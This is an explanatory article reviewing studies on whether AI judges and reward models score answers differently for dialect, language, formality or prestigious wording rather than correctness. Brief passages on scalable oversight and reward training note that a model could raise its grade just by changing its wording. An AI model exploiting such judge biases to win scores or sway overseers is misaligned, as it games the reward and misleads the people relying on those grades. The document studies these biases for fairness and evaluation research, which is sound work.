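# Do AI judges reward prestigious-sounding language over correct answers?

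## What is a matched-guise experiment, and how is it applied to AI judges?

A matched-guise experiment measures how people react to a way of speaking or writing, separately from how they react to the content. Participants rate the same content in two or more language varieties. Since only the variety changes, any difference in the ratings comes from the variety. Each version is called a guise, and the difference in ratings between two guises is called the guise effect. Psychologists in Montreal introduced the method in 1960 to study attitudes towards French and English, and researchers have since adapted it to AI language models.

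The method matters for AI because AI systems now do much of the grading of other AI systems. An AI judge is any model that scores or compares outputs, and its judgments should depend on the quality of the answers. If they also depend on formal, technical or confident wording, a model can get a better grade just by changing how it writes. A matched-guise experiment tests for this by giving the judge the same answer in two wordings and comparing the scores.

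### Lambert's experiment of 1960

Wallace Lambert and three colleagues translated a two-and-a-half-minute passage of French philosophical prose into English. Four bilingual men recorded it in both languages, and two other men recorded it once each as fillers, one in French and one in English. Listeners heard the ten recordings in alternating languages, with the same man's two recordings as far apart as possible. According to the original procedure, quoted at length in Soukup's *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, the experimenters told listeners to expect ten different voices and did not mention that some of the men would speak twice.

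The listeners, English Canadian and French Canadian college students, rated each voice on traits such as intelligence and dependability, using six-point scales from "very little" to "very much". According to Preston (1963), whose McGill thesis *Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices* followed up the study, the researchers subtracted each listener's rating of a speaker's French voice from the rating of his English voice on each trait. A score of +3 on intelligence meant that a listener rated the same man three points more intelligent when he spoke English.

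Both English and French Canadian listeners rated the English guises more favourably overall, but a university handout by Schiffman records that French-speaking listeners rated the French guises higher on religiosity and kindness. The ratings correlated only weakly with separate measures of each listener's attitudes, so Lambert's team concluded that the ratings reflected stereotypes common to the whole community.

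The control was imperfect, though. Preston points out that one of the four men spoke Parisian French and another a lower-class rural Canadian French, while every English guise was middle-class Montreal English. Part of the "language" effect could therefore have been a class effect. When Preston repeated the experiment with eight speakers, half of them women and all educated and middle-class in both languages, the results were more mixed. English Canadians tended to prefer the men in English and the women in French. French Canadians tended to rate European French above English and Canadian French below it. In nearly every group, changing the speaker produced almost twice as many significant differences as changing the language.

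Written guises remove the voice but have a similar problem. Rewriting an answer to make it more formal may also make it longer, clearer or more accurate, and the judge may be responding to those changes rather than the formality.

Soukup also doubts that the deception is necessary. In a pilot for a study in Oman, a young man rated recordings of his own aunt speaking Arabic and Baluchi, a minority language there. He recognised her but still rated her as sounding much less educated in Baluchi. This is only one anecdote, but it is relevant to AI judges, which are often shown two wordings side by side. The wording may still affect their ratings even when they correctly identify the content as the same.

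### The parts of a prestige register

Linguists distinguish dialect, register and style, which everyday talk about "good English" treats as one thing. A dialect is the language of a regional, social-class or ethnic group, with its own grammar and vocabulary. A register is the language of an activity or subject, such as law or surgery, and differs from other registers mostly in its terms. A style is a level of formality, and *Standard English* (Trudgill, 2020) describes styles as ranging from very formal to very informal. The three can vary independently. A surgeon can describe an operation informally while using medical terms, and a speaker of African American English (AAE) can speak formally in AAE.

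Trudgill insists that Standard English is not a style. Stubbs (1986) finds the two harder to separate, and places Standard English where dialect and function intersect. Stubbs also ties it to the power and wealth of the educated middle classes, noting that success in British public examinations depends heavily on mastering its written form. Trudgill's view is more useful for designing an experiment because it lets the experimenter change one thing at a time. Stubbs's view is closer to the texts that an AI judge evaluates, in which standard grammar and formal wording usually occur together.

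A prestige register is wording that a society associates with education or authority. It has five separable parts: standard dialect, formality, technical vocabulary, complex syntax and confident phrasing. For example, a plain answer in standard English to the question "Why does ice float?" is "Ice floats because it takes up more room than the water it froze from." Each row below changes one of the five parts in that answer.

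| Part changed | The answer rewritten |
|---|---|
| Standard dialect (removed) | Ice float because it take up more room than the water it froze from. |
| Formality | Ice floats because it occupies more space than the water from which it formed. |
| Technical vocabulary | Ice floats because its density is lower than that of liquid water. |
| Complex syntax | That ice floats is a consequence of its taking up more room than the water it froze from. |
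| Confident phrasing | Ice clearly floats because it takes up more room than the water it froze from. |

In the dialect row, the reworded answer is less prestigious than the plain one, which is already in standard English. It drops the "-s" from the verb, a feature of AAE. In the last row, "clearly" is a booster, a word that strengthens commitment to a claim, while a hedge such as "may" weakens it.

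Even these small rewrites change more than the intended feature. "From which" arguably changes the syntax as well as the formality. The technical version is worse, because "density" names the relevant quantity, and a fair examiner might give it an extra mark for content. Experiments that change everything at once produce sentences like "The buoyancy of ice is unquestionably a consequence of the reduction in density that accompanies solidification." If a judge prefers that sentence, the preference could come from any of several changes in wording, or from the extra precision.

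### Reward models and LLM judges

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested the two main forms of AI judge, reward models and LLM judges. A reward model, trained on preference data, reads a prompt and a response and outputs a numerical score, usually without written criteria. An LLM judge is a general language model that a user prompts to grade an answer or choose between answers, often with a rubric and a scale such as 1 to 5.

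The preference data for a reward model consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. To learn from such pairs, many reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of responses A and B. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

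If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's probability to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the model so that the formula assigns a high probability to the choices in the data. If raters tended to choose the answer with more prestigious-sounding language, the model can fit their choices by adding points for that language.

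The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding five points to both doesn't change the result, so training on pairs does not by itself ensure that a score of 3 means the same thing from one prompt to the next.

An LLM judge needs no special training. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which the judge receives an instruction and one or more candidate answers and returns a preference, a score or an explanation. The judge can grade one answer on its own (absolute scoring) or choose between two shown together (pairwise scoring). Developers like such judges because human annotation is slow and expensive, and they would have to repeat it whenever a model or prompt changes.

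In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model is trained by writing responses, which a reward model judges and scores, and an algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely. In evaluation, judges rank models and filter outputs, for example by blocking every response that scores below a safety threshold.

Judges are also used in scalable oversight, a set of methods in which a weaker judge, human or AI, supervises a more capable system. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and each can attack the other's case. In another, consultancy, one system argues for a single answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. The judge often cannot work out the answer alone and has to rely on what the systems write, so a bias toward certain kinds of wording could do more damage here than in marking arithmetic.

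### From listeners to language models

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted Lambert's method to language models and called it matched guise probing. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) with translations into standard American English. In one pair, the AAE tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They placed each text in a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave to next words such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

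For an adjective $x$ and $n$ pairs of texts, with $a_i$ in AAE and $s_i$ in standard English, the measure is the average log ratio

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x \mid a_i)}{p(x \mid s_i)}.$$

A positive value means that the model links the adjective more strongly with the AAE writer. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after an AAE tweet and 0.1% after its translation, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. No prompt mentions race. The model processes each text separately, so the experiment doesn't need to deceive a listener.

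Across 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the adjectives most strongly associated with African American English (AAE) included "dirty", "lazy", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked the same models explicitly about African Americans, the associations were much more positive. The dialect also changed the models' hypothetical decisions. When a tweet was the only evidence in a trial, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases if the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% if it was in standard English. Larger models showed more of this hidden prejudice, and training with human feedback had no clear effect on it.

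Hofmann and colleagues tested models that are now outdated, and they measured what those models associate with a writer, not how they grade answers. A tweet about bad dreams has no correct answer, and a model could link AAE with laziness but still correctly grade a sum written in AAE. Researchers have since run a different experiment on reward models to test whether judges lower an answer's score because of its dialect.

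Lambert's design confounded language with social class, and comparing AAE with standard English similarly confounds prestige with race. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tried to separate prestige from race by adding Nigerian Standard English, an educated variety, and Nigerian Pidgin, a stigmatised one. They measured how strongly ten models linked speakers of each variety with adjectives for tenants, neighbours and roommates. The models linked AAE and Pidgin speakers with more negative adjectives than speakers of standard American English, and Nigerian Standard English speakers with fewer. This looks like an effect of prestige, since the two Nigerian varieties share a nationality. All the effects were small, at most about 0.2 in Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation.

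The models may instead have favoured text that was easy to predict, whatever its social standing. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and those in Nigerian Standard English were easier for the ten models to predict than even the standard American ones, which people wrote. Abdullah and Orji also report a penalty for Nigerian Standard English among neighbours and roommates, but they average the scores for positive and negative adjectives, and a negative score is unfavourable for the first group and favourable for the second. Separate scores show fewer negative associations in both settings and almost no change in positive ones.

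Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, brought the method closer to grading by asking three models to rate the same tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as how articulate or how rude each tweet was. When the models rated tweets one at a time, they scored the standard English versions higher on articulateness, by about 0.6 to 0.7 in Cohen's d. When they saw the standard English and dialect versions together, the gaps generally grew, in one model by about half on average, although other versions of Llama did not consistently show the same growth. Absolute and pairwise scoring can therefore give different guise effects for the same texts, so results from one may not hold for the other. The ratings still measured impressions rather than correctness.

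### Score, verdict and correctness

The claim that AI judges reward prestigious wording can mean that such wording changes an answer's score, that it changes which of two answers the judge prefers, or that it makes a wrong answer beat a right one. Evidence for one of these effects is often weak evidence for the next.

A judge's scores can change without changing which response it prefers. Zhou and colleagues gave eight judges the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, which is close to Lambert's original contrast. Average scores shifted by up to about half a point on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew scored well, while the reward models gave English, the most prestigious language, the lowest scores of all. Yet the judges mostly still picked the better response of each pair, with accuracy often above 90%. Both responses in a pair were in the same language, so any bonus they shared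 cancelled out in the Bradley-Terry formula.

A score difference between languages can change which answers pass when a developer applies a fixed threshold. One reward model scored a poor answer to a loaded question about free speech at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. A filter with a single cut-off blocked the English version and passed the Ukrainian one.

Changing the language of the answers can also change a judge's verdicts even when the judge has no consistent preference for one language. Yin presented 419 pairs of answers to four LLM judges in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts differed from the English ones, and most of those changes turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one or the reverse. But when Yin paired a correct English answer with its own Chinese translation, the judges called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases, and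 the remaining verdicts favoured Chinese more often than English. Some of the changes may come from the translations, which a language model wrote, but between 9.1% and 13.8% of verdicts still changed when the 19 items flagged by an automatic check were removed.

Suppose a right answer leads a wrong one by $h$ points when both have the same wording, and prestige wording adds $g$ points. If only the wrong answer has the prestige wording, the right answer's lead shrinks to $h-g$, so wording outweighs correctness when $g$ is larger than $h$. With $h=1$ and $g=0.4$, the formula gives the right answer about a 65% chance of winning, down from 73%. With $g=1.5$, that chance drops to about 38%. Real judges may not add points this neatly, but the arithmetic shows why the size of a guise effect means little on its own. Between two equally good answers, $h$ is zero, and even a slight bonus can decide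 the verdict without making it less accurate. When a question is too hard for the judge, $h$ may also be close to zero, and the same bonus can make the wrong answer win.

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Yin set wording against correctness in this way, because they translated both answers in each pair. A direct test would have to pair a plain correct answer with a false one in prestigious-sounding language. For the question about ice, the false answer could be "The buoyancy of ice is unquestionably attributable to the air that it entrains during solidification." The same judge must also compare the two explanations when both are plain. If it picks the correct one then, but the false one when only that one is dressed up, the wording has changed its verdict. If it picks the false one both times, the error may come from a gap in the model's knowledge of why ice floats.

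## Do AI judges give lower scores to non-standard dialects?

Reward models score answers much lower after software rewrites them from standard English into African American English (AAE). When people write the AAE instead, most of that penalty disappears, and many reward models slightly favor AAE. Whether a study finds a dialect penalty therefore depends heavily on the source of its AAE, and on whether it changed the dialect of the answer or only of the question.

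### Seventeen reward models and two sources of AAE

The main experiment, *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), tested 17 reward models with roughly 2 to 20 billion parameters. It used RewardBench, a benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The researchers removed items that contained computer code and applied two sets of rules to the remaining 1,843. One set changes the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and the other changes the spelling to imitate pronunciation, so that "the" can become "deh".

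In the first test, they translated the prompt and both responses into AAE, then counted how often each model still gave the better response the higher score. The models did so 70% to 89% of the time in standard English. All 17 did worse in AAE, by 1 to 7 percentage points (4 on average), and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

This isn't yet a guise effect. Both responses are in AAE, so a penalty that hit them equally would cancel out. The drop suggests instead that the models are worse at telling a good answer from a bad one in AAE. A plausible reason is that they saw very little of it in training: a dialect classifier gave the preference data behind 13 of the models an average AAE score of only 0.05 to 0.08 out of 1. (The other four models have no public training data.)

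In some items, though, the penalty can't cancel out, because the rules change only one response. When the prompt asked for 45 divided by 9, the correct response became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." The wrong response, "22.5", had no words to translate. One reward model had chosen the correct response in standard English but now chose 22.5, so a change of wording did make a wrong answer beat a right one. Something similar happened with a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, where the better response was a long refusal and the worse one was "1234". But the arithmetic example is also hard to read, because the rules deleted the "is" between the 9 and the 5, and a human marker might hesitate over it too.

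To measure the guise effect directly, Mire and colleagues compared each model's scores for the same responses in standard English and African American English (AAE). All 17 models gave the standard English versions higher scores on average. The effect sizes ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 in Cohen's d, which is medium to large by the usual convention.

They then repeated the comparison on 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. Most of these were the tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used for matched guise probing. This time six models preferred standard English and 11 leaned towards AAE, nine of them significantly. The effects ranged from 0.34 in favour of standard English to 0.65 in favour of AAE, with an average close to zero. A model's result on one set was also a poor guide to its result on the other, as these four show (positive numbers favour standard English):

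| Reward model | Machine-translated pairs (d) | Human-written pairs (d) |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | 0.87 | −0.26 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Qwen1.5-7B-Chat had the weakest preference for standard English on the machine-translated pairs and the strongest on the human-written ones.

### Why the two sets of pairs disagree

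The most obvious possible cause is the translation. AAE-speaking linguistics students had earlier checked the spelling rules on social media posts, and rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. On RewardBench's longer and more formal responses, the output is often strange. "Person" becomes "pussen", and some words turn into different words, so "types of financial crimes" becomes "tops of financial crimes" and "manage" becomes "manned".

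The dialect classifier barely recognised these texts as AAE. It gave the translated versions of the better responses an average score of 0.10 for AAE and 0.59 for white-aligned English, whereas the human-written AAE scored 0.39 and 0.34. The texts that looked least like AAE therefore received the large penalties. A judge that marks down misspellings would produce this result even if it didn't penalise AAE itself, and marking down "tops of financial crimes" is arguably correct.

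RewardBench's standard English text was also rewritten in AAE, whereas the tweets were originally in AAE and were rewritten in standard English. If reward models give higher scores to original text than to rewritten text, standard English would score higher in RewardBench and AAE would score higher in the tweets. This is roughly what happened, so neither set can rule out that explanation.

The human-written pairs have a problem of their own because they are tweets, not answers to prompts. Mire and colleagues left the prompt empty and say the effect on the scores is unclear. The empty prompt could easily hide a real penalty, because a model that has learned to reward helpful answers may have little to go on when it scores a tweet in either dialect.

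The way some of the models compute a score may matter as well. Five of the 17 are language models that developers trained on preference data by direct preference optimisation (DPO), without a separate reward model. Their score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of the response after that training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability before it. The three strongest leans towards AAE, from 0.44 to 0.65, all come from DPO models. Among the other 12 models, the effects stay between 0.26 in favour of AAE and 0.33 in favour of standard English. It's hard to say what a log ratio for a tweet with no prompt measures, so those three results deserve less weight.

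Mire and colleagues also correlated each model's scores with the classifier's rating of how AAE-like each text was. On the human-written set, nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to the more AAE-like texts, which is slightly better evidence of a penalty than the paired comparison. But this correlation compares texts with different content, so it lacks the main advantage of a matched-guise experiment.

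*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites earlier work showing that AAE made from standard English by rules or by a language model understates the effects of the real dialect. This suggests that artificial AAE should make a penalty look smaller, but the reward-model results point the other way. Both could be right, because grammar rules alone might create a mild version of AAE, while the respelling adds distortions that no real speaker would produce.

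*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used 17,479 real tweets in African American English (AAE), each paired with a machine-made standard version. It split each tweet in two and measured how six open models continued the first half. Even after an AAE opening, all six found the standard continuation more predictable than the AAE one. This preference was strongest for texts with AAE clause structures, above all negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". The results varied more when the models had to choose between the two continuations. Phi-4 picked the standard one 59.9% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 was close to even, and Gemma-3 picked the AAE one 63.4% of the time, but only 42.9% of the time on a separate set of 2,000 pairs. The study tested how models continue text rather than how they grade it, and a model can find AAE less predictable without giving it a lower score.

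### Standard replies to AAE prompts

Reward models score standard English replies above African American English (AAE) replies even when the user writes in AAE, so a preference for matching the user's dialect can't explain the scores. Mire and colleagues paired each AAE prompt with the same response in both dialects, and all 17 models gave the standard version the higher score, with effects from 0.34 to 0.85. After a standard English prompt, the effects ranged from 0.39 to 0.96. The AAE prompts weakened this preference in 13 of the models, but only slightly.

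The responses here are the same machine-made ones, so this result inherits their problems. The models may be rejecting "pussen" again.

It's also unclear that replying in standard English is wrong. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research which found that Black users wanted to decide for themselves when a model uses AAE. A judge with a fixed preference for either standard English or AAE takes that choice away.

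### When only the question is in AAE

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, in a way that avoids machine-made AAE. The material was ReDial, a set of about 1,200 reasoning problems that AAE speakers had rewritten in AAE. Yang gave each model a problem together with its correct answer and measured the gap

$$\Delta r_i = r(x_i^{\text{standard}}, y_i) - r(x_i^{\text{AAE}}, y_i),$$

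where $x_i$ is the problem, $y_i$ the answer and $r$ the score. The answer $y_i$ is identical in both terms. Only the question changes dialect.

So this experiment tests whether the same correct answer earns a different score depending on the dialect of the request, not whether a judge prefers answers in standard English. That matters for fairness and for training, where the score should depend on how well the model answered and not on the user's dialect. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could raise its own score by writing differently.

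Eight of the ten models gave significantly different scores depending on the dialect of the question. Five of these scored higher when the question was in standard English and three when it was in AAE. On average, the models favoured standard English for algorithm problems and AAE for logic and planning problems, with no significant difference for maths. Yang reports that these task-level effects were at most 0.25 in Cohen's d. Judging from the test statistics, the effect was larger, at about 0.42, for the most affected single model, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

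The Allen Institute for AI built two other reward models in the set on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama architecture, one from the base version and one from the version Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The first favoured questions in standard English by 0.41 points, and the second favoured questions in AAE by 0.19. A stable prejudice against AAE speakers should not reverse like this. The gaps look more like side effects of each model's training, which makes them harder to predict and correct for.

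Yang also scored isolated words and word fragments as answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word or subword. Each appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", or only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The dialect items scored higher, by about 0.27 in Cohen's d. Yang concludes that any penalty comes from whole texts, not individual words.

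That conclusion is reasonable for these models, but the word test is not a matched-guise experiment. "Calculate" and "wanna" mean different things, and "Calculate" is an especially poor answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The standard list comes partly from maths and programming problems, so the models may score its words lower because of their meaning.

### What happens before a judge gives a score

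In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang finds that dialects are at a disadvantage at every stage of building and using a language model, starting with the tokeniser, which splits text into the units that a model reads. AAE tweets needed about 0.07 more units per word than their standard versions. But this was not the main problem, because when Yang made nine models read the text one character at a time, the gap in accuracy between standard and AAE questions grew in five of them and shrank in four.

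The models appear to detect that the two versions mean the same thing. An embedding model, which represents texts as vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, gave the AAE tweets and their standard versions an average similarity of 0.92, against 0.41 for unrelated texts. But nine models that had only been pre-trained, meaning trained to predict huge amounts of text, all predicted AAE less accurately. Their loss was on average 0.56 nats per token higher on AAE. Since loss is the negative logarithm of probability, a typical token in an AAE problem got about 57% of the probability of one in the standard version ($e^{-0.56} \approx 0.57$).

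Yang then compared gradients, the adjustments that training on a text would make to a model's parameters. The gradients for the standard English and AAE versions of the same problem had a similarity of 0.35, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, while those for two unrelated problems in standard English had a similarity of 0.57. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard English text had about the same effect as changing it to AAE, with a similarity of 0.36. The comparison with unrelated problems is a little unfair, because they came from the same benchmark and shared its format and style. Still, the result fits the idea that these models handle AAE as unfamiliar text.

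When models had to solve the problems, all eight did worse on the AAE versions, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5, one of the eight, lost about 3 points when it reasoned step by step. Random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered performance by no more than about 1.2 points. An LLM judge that has to solve a problem before grading an answer to it could make the same mistakes. AAE speakers would then get less accurate scores, but not necessarily lower ones.

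Yang did not train any models, so the study can't show that the differences in pre-training cause the gaps in reward. Evidence from other languages counts against one explanation the study leaves open, that judges mark down AAE because it is less predictable.

### Unfamiliar languages sometimes score higher

Zhou and colleagues found that reward models gave higher scores to languages with less text on the web. Their eight judges gave English some of the lowest scores among 23 languages. The researchers also measured how unpredictable each response was to the model underlying the judge. Languages with less predictable responses got higher average scores (rank correlation 0.81), but within a single language, less predictable chat responses tended to score lower. We therefore can't use the extra 0.56 nats for AAE to predict whether a judge will score it higher or lower.

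Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern. Both gave their highest scores to languages such as Hindi and Hebrew. On safety questions, Qwen3-32B's highest- and lowest-scoring languages differed by 1.28 points on a five-point scale.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite result by showing judges two answers at once. The study used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. It paired a correct answer in English with a wrong answer in another language, then swapped the languages. When the question was in English, most of the seven judges were more accurate if the correct answer was in English, so they were choosing that answer partly because it was in English. When the question was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya Expanse still favoured English almost everywhere, while M-Prometheus,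 which its developers trained for multilingual grading, favoured the language of the question. Predictability explained only part of these preferences, since a preference between languages remained when two answers were equally predictable.

Which languages a judge favours seems to depend on the judge and the task as well as the scoring format. Absolute scoring does not always favour small languages. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which absolute scores were lower for languages with less training data. Pairwise scoring does not always favour English either, as Yin's pairwise judges mostly called a tie between English and Chinese versions of the same answer.

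The language studies show that AI judges don't always penalize unfamiliar wording, but they provide no direct evidence about prestige. Hindi and Hebrew are standard languages with plenty of prestige where people speak them, and they differ from English in script and grammar far more than AAE does.

### German dialects and judgments about the writer

The most consistent evidence of prejudice comes from studies that ask models about people. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) took 350 Wikipedia articles in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian and Low German, and produced standard German versions that a native speaker corrected. They presented ten models with a dialect writer and a standard German writer and asked them to assign adjectives such as "scholarly" or "illiterate" to one or the other. On their bias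 score, which runs from −1 to 1, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for the trait "uneducated", meaning that every choice matched the stereotype.

The models also had to make decisions about the writers, such as who should apply to be a psychiatrist and who a farmworker. In decisions about education, GPT-5 Mini made the stereotypical choice about 95% of the time. Whenever a larger and a smaller model of the same family differed significantly on these decisions, the larger one showed more bias against dialect text. The models had to choose between the two writers, so even a slight but consistent bias would push the score towards the extreme of 1.

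Bui and colleagues also tested the models on standard German texts in which they had randomly corrupted about half of the words with typos and wrong words. The reward-model experiment lacks this check. For every trait except friendliness, the models showed more bias against real dialect than against the corrupted text. So at least for German, and for judgments about the writer, the models are reacting to more than bad spelling.

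Katharina von der Wense, one of the researchers, warns in Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) that language often serves as a proxy for competence in education and hiring. An AI judge could also treat it that way when grading an answer, but the German study didn't have models grade answers. Kondapally and colleagues came a little closer to testing this by having models rate tweets one at a time. The standard English versions got a 4 out of 5 for calmness 912 more times than the African American English versions.

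Rating toxicity is closer to what judges do in practice. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) had five LLM judges rate the toxicity of texts in 60 language varieties. The ratings shifted with dialect, but the judges' disagreement with human raters was the more persistent problem.

### How consistent is the penalty?

Reward models consistently give dialect answers lower scores only when the AAE is machine-made. All 17 models did so, but those texts contain obvious errors. When people wrote the AAE, whether scores rise or fall varies by model, and when only the question is in AAE, it varies by task. The drop in accuracy is more consistent. Every reward model became worse at picking the better response, and every model that Yang tested solved fewer problems, in that case with AAE written by speakers.

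AAE therefore probably makes current judges' grading less reliable and also lowers scores by an unknown and possibly small amount. To measure that penalty, researchers would need AAE speakers to write full answers to ordinary prompts, and would compare these with standard versions of the same answers. Mire and colleagues asked for such a dataset in 2025. Including a standard version of each answer with mistakes added, as in the German study, would also help separate the effect of AAE on scores from the effect of mistakes.

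## Does formal or technical wording raise the score of the same answer?

It depends on the task. Two LLM judges took up to 1.9 points out of 10 off essays for informal language, but hardly marked down informal answers in maths and programming. Reward models picked jargon-heavy answers about half the time, which shows no preference, but people picked them far less often. Long words and sentences barely affected the scores from a marking system that looks for specific content.

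### Informal essays lose points, informal maths mostly doesn't

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers in standard academic English to 60 questions, 20 each on maths, Python programming and argumentative essays about social topics. They then made three other versions of each answer, one with grammar and spelling errors, one in informal language and one in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. One informal maths answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides", and the non-native version of the same answer contained "2x is becoming 8".

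Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded the 60 originals and the 180 rewrites on a scale from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to penalise "grammar, spelling, punctuation, or writing style", and a separate line told them not to penalise informal or non-standard English. The essays still lost points:

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 70B | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
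| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In maths and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons was significant, with Qwen scoring maths answers 0.40 points lower when they had non-native phrasing. With 12 tests at the 5% level, one such result could easily be due to chance.

Jadhav and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 4.25 for Llama's penalty on informal essays. Their figures fit a version of d that divides the average penalty by the standard deviation of the penalties, here about 0.45 points. The value is large mainly because the penalty was consistent, with most essays losing about two points, and not because the penalty was four times the normal spread of essay scores.

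Twenty essays are enough to detect an effect this consistent. But the same three researchers wrote all of them, so they reflect one idea of informal writing. The small sample is a bigger problem for maths and programming, where the experiment could have missed a penalty of 0.1 or 0.2 points.

The maths result is also limited by a ceiling effect. Both models gave most maths answers a near-perfect score whatever the style, and those scores had essentially no correlation with the researchers' own. If a model gives 10 to any answer with the right final line, a formal answer can't score higher. The same model might still prefer the formal answer if it had to choose between the two, but this experiment only had models score each answer on its own.

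Every original answer was also correct, and the researchers gave each one a score from 7 to 10. The experiment therefore can't show whether formal wording would raise the score of a wrong answer. It also can't show whether even more formal wording would raise scores further, because ordinary academic English was the most formal style it included.

### Is an informal essay an equal essay?

Informal wording such as "u gotta" doesn't make a correct math answer like "x = 4" wrong. But it can change the quality of an essay, which depends partly on how precisely the essay states and connects its claims. If an essay argues that a congestion charge "may reduce emissions in cities with good public transport" and the informal version says it'll "totally cut pollution", the rewrite drops the qualifications, and a lower mark would be fair. Jadhav and colleagues meant to keep the content the same, but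 they had no independent readers grade the rewrites to check.

Human markers reward style in essays too. Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, studied persuasive essays by American school students, which trained markers had scored from 1 to 6. The top score required "clear and consistent mastery of writing". A language model rewrote each essay in several styles, and a statistical model fitted to the human scores predicted each rewrite's score. Students from better-off families scored 0.67 points higher on average. Kunievsky and Pertusi attribute 69% of that gap to content and 26% to style, and style's share was larger for older students.

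They also point out that markers often can't separate the two, and may see an idea as weaker because the student expressed it badly. An LLM judge might have learned to do the same from human writing and ratings. Still, the prompt in Jadhav and colleagues' experiment explicitly ruled out marks for style, so either the models failed to follow it, or the informal rewrites really were weaker essays, or both.

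The essays with grammar errors are a cleaner test because the errors don't change the argument. These essays lost only 0.60 and 0.30 points.

### A marking system that mostly ignores vocabulary

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, found almost no effect of wording in a system built to ignore it. They used 545 real student answers to a situational judgement test, which describes a problem between people and asks how to handle it. GPT-5 mini rewrote every answer at several levels of difficulty, which they measured with the Flesch–Kincaid reading grade:

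$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word has a grade of about 10, meaning it suits a tenth grader. At 1.8 syllables per word, the grade rises to about 13.5.

The original answers averaged a reading grade level of 10.5 and a score of 3.11 out of 5. The simplest rewrites, at grade 3.2, scored 2.89 (Cohen's d = −0.19 relative to the originals), and the most complex, at grade 13.2, scored 3.22 (d = 0.10). In one example, a student suggested that two project leaders "could have combined structure with input". The simplified version had them "make a plan and ask the group to help", and both versions scored 4.6.

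Scores rose slightly with reading grade, by 0.33 points from the lowest grade to the highest. But the simplest rewrites were also shorter, averaging 42 words against 54 for the originals, so they may have lost some content. Spelling mattered even less, as randomly changing 30% of the characters, which leaves a text barely legible, lowered the average score by only 0.13 points. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which human raters did mark down spelling errors.

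The system's design probably helps. Language models from the GPT-5 family check an answer for specific behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict, and a regression fitted to human ratings converts the results into a score. In Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, the model chose the mark itself using a general rubric. That might also explain why essays lost more than maths answers, since a maths answer gives the judge something definite to check. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't show which difference matters. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and they examined only their own system.

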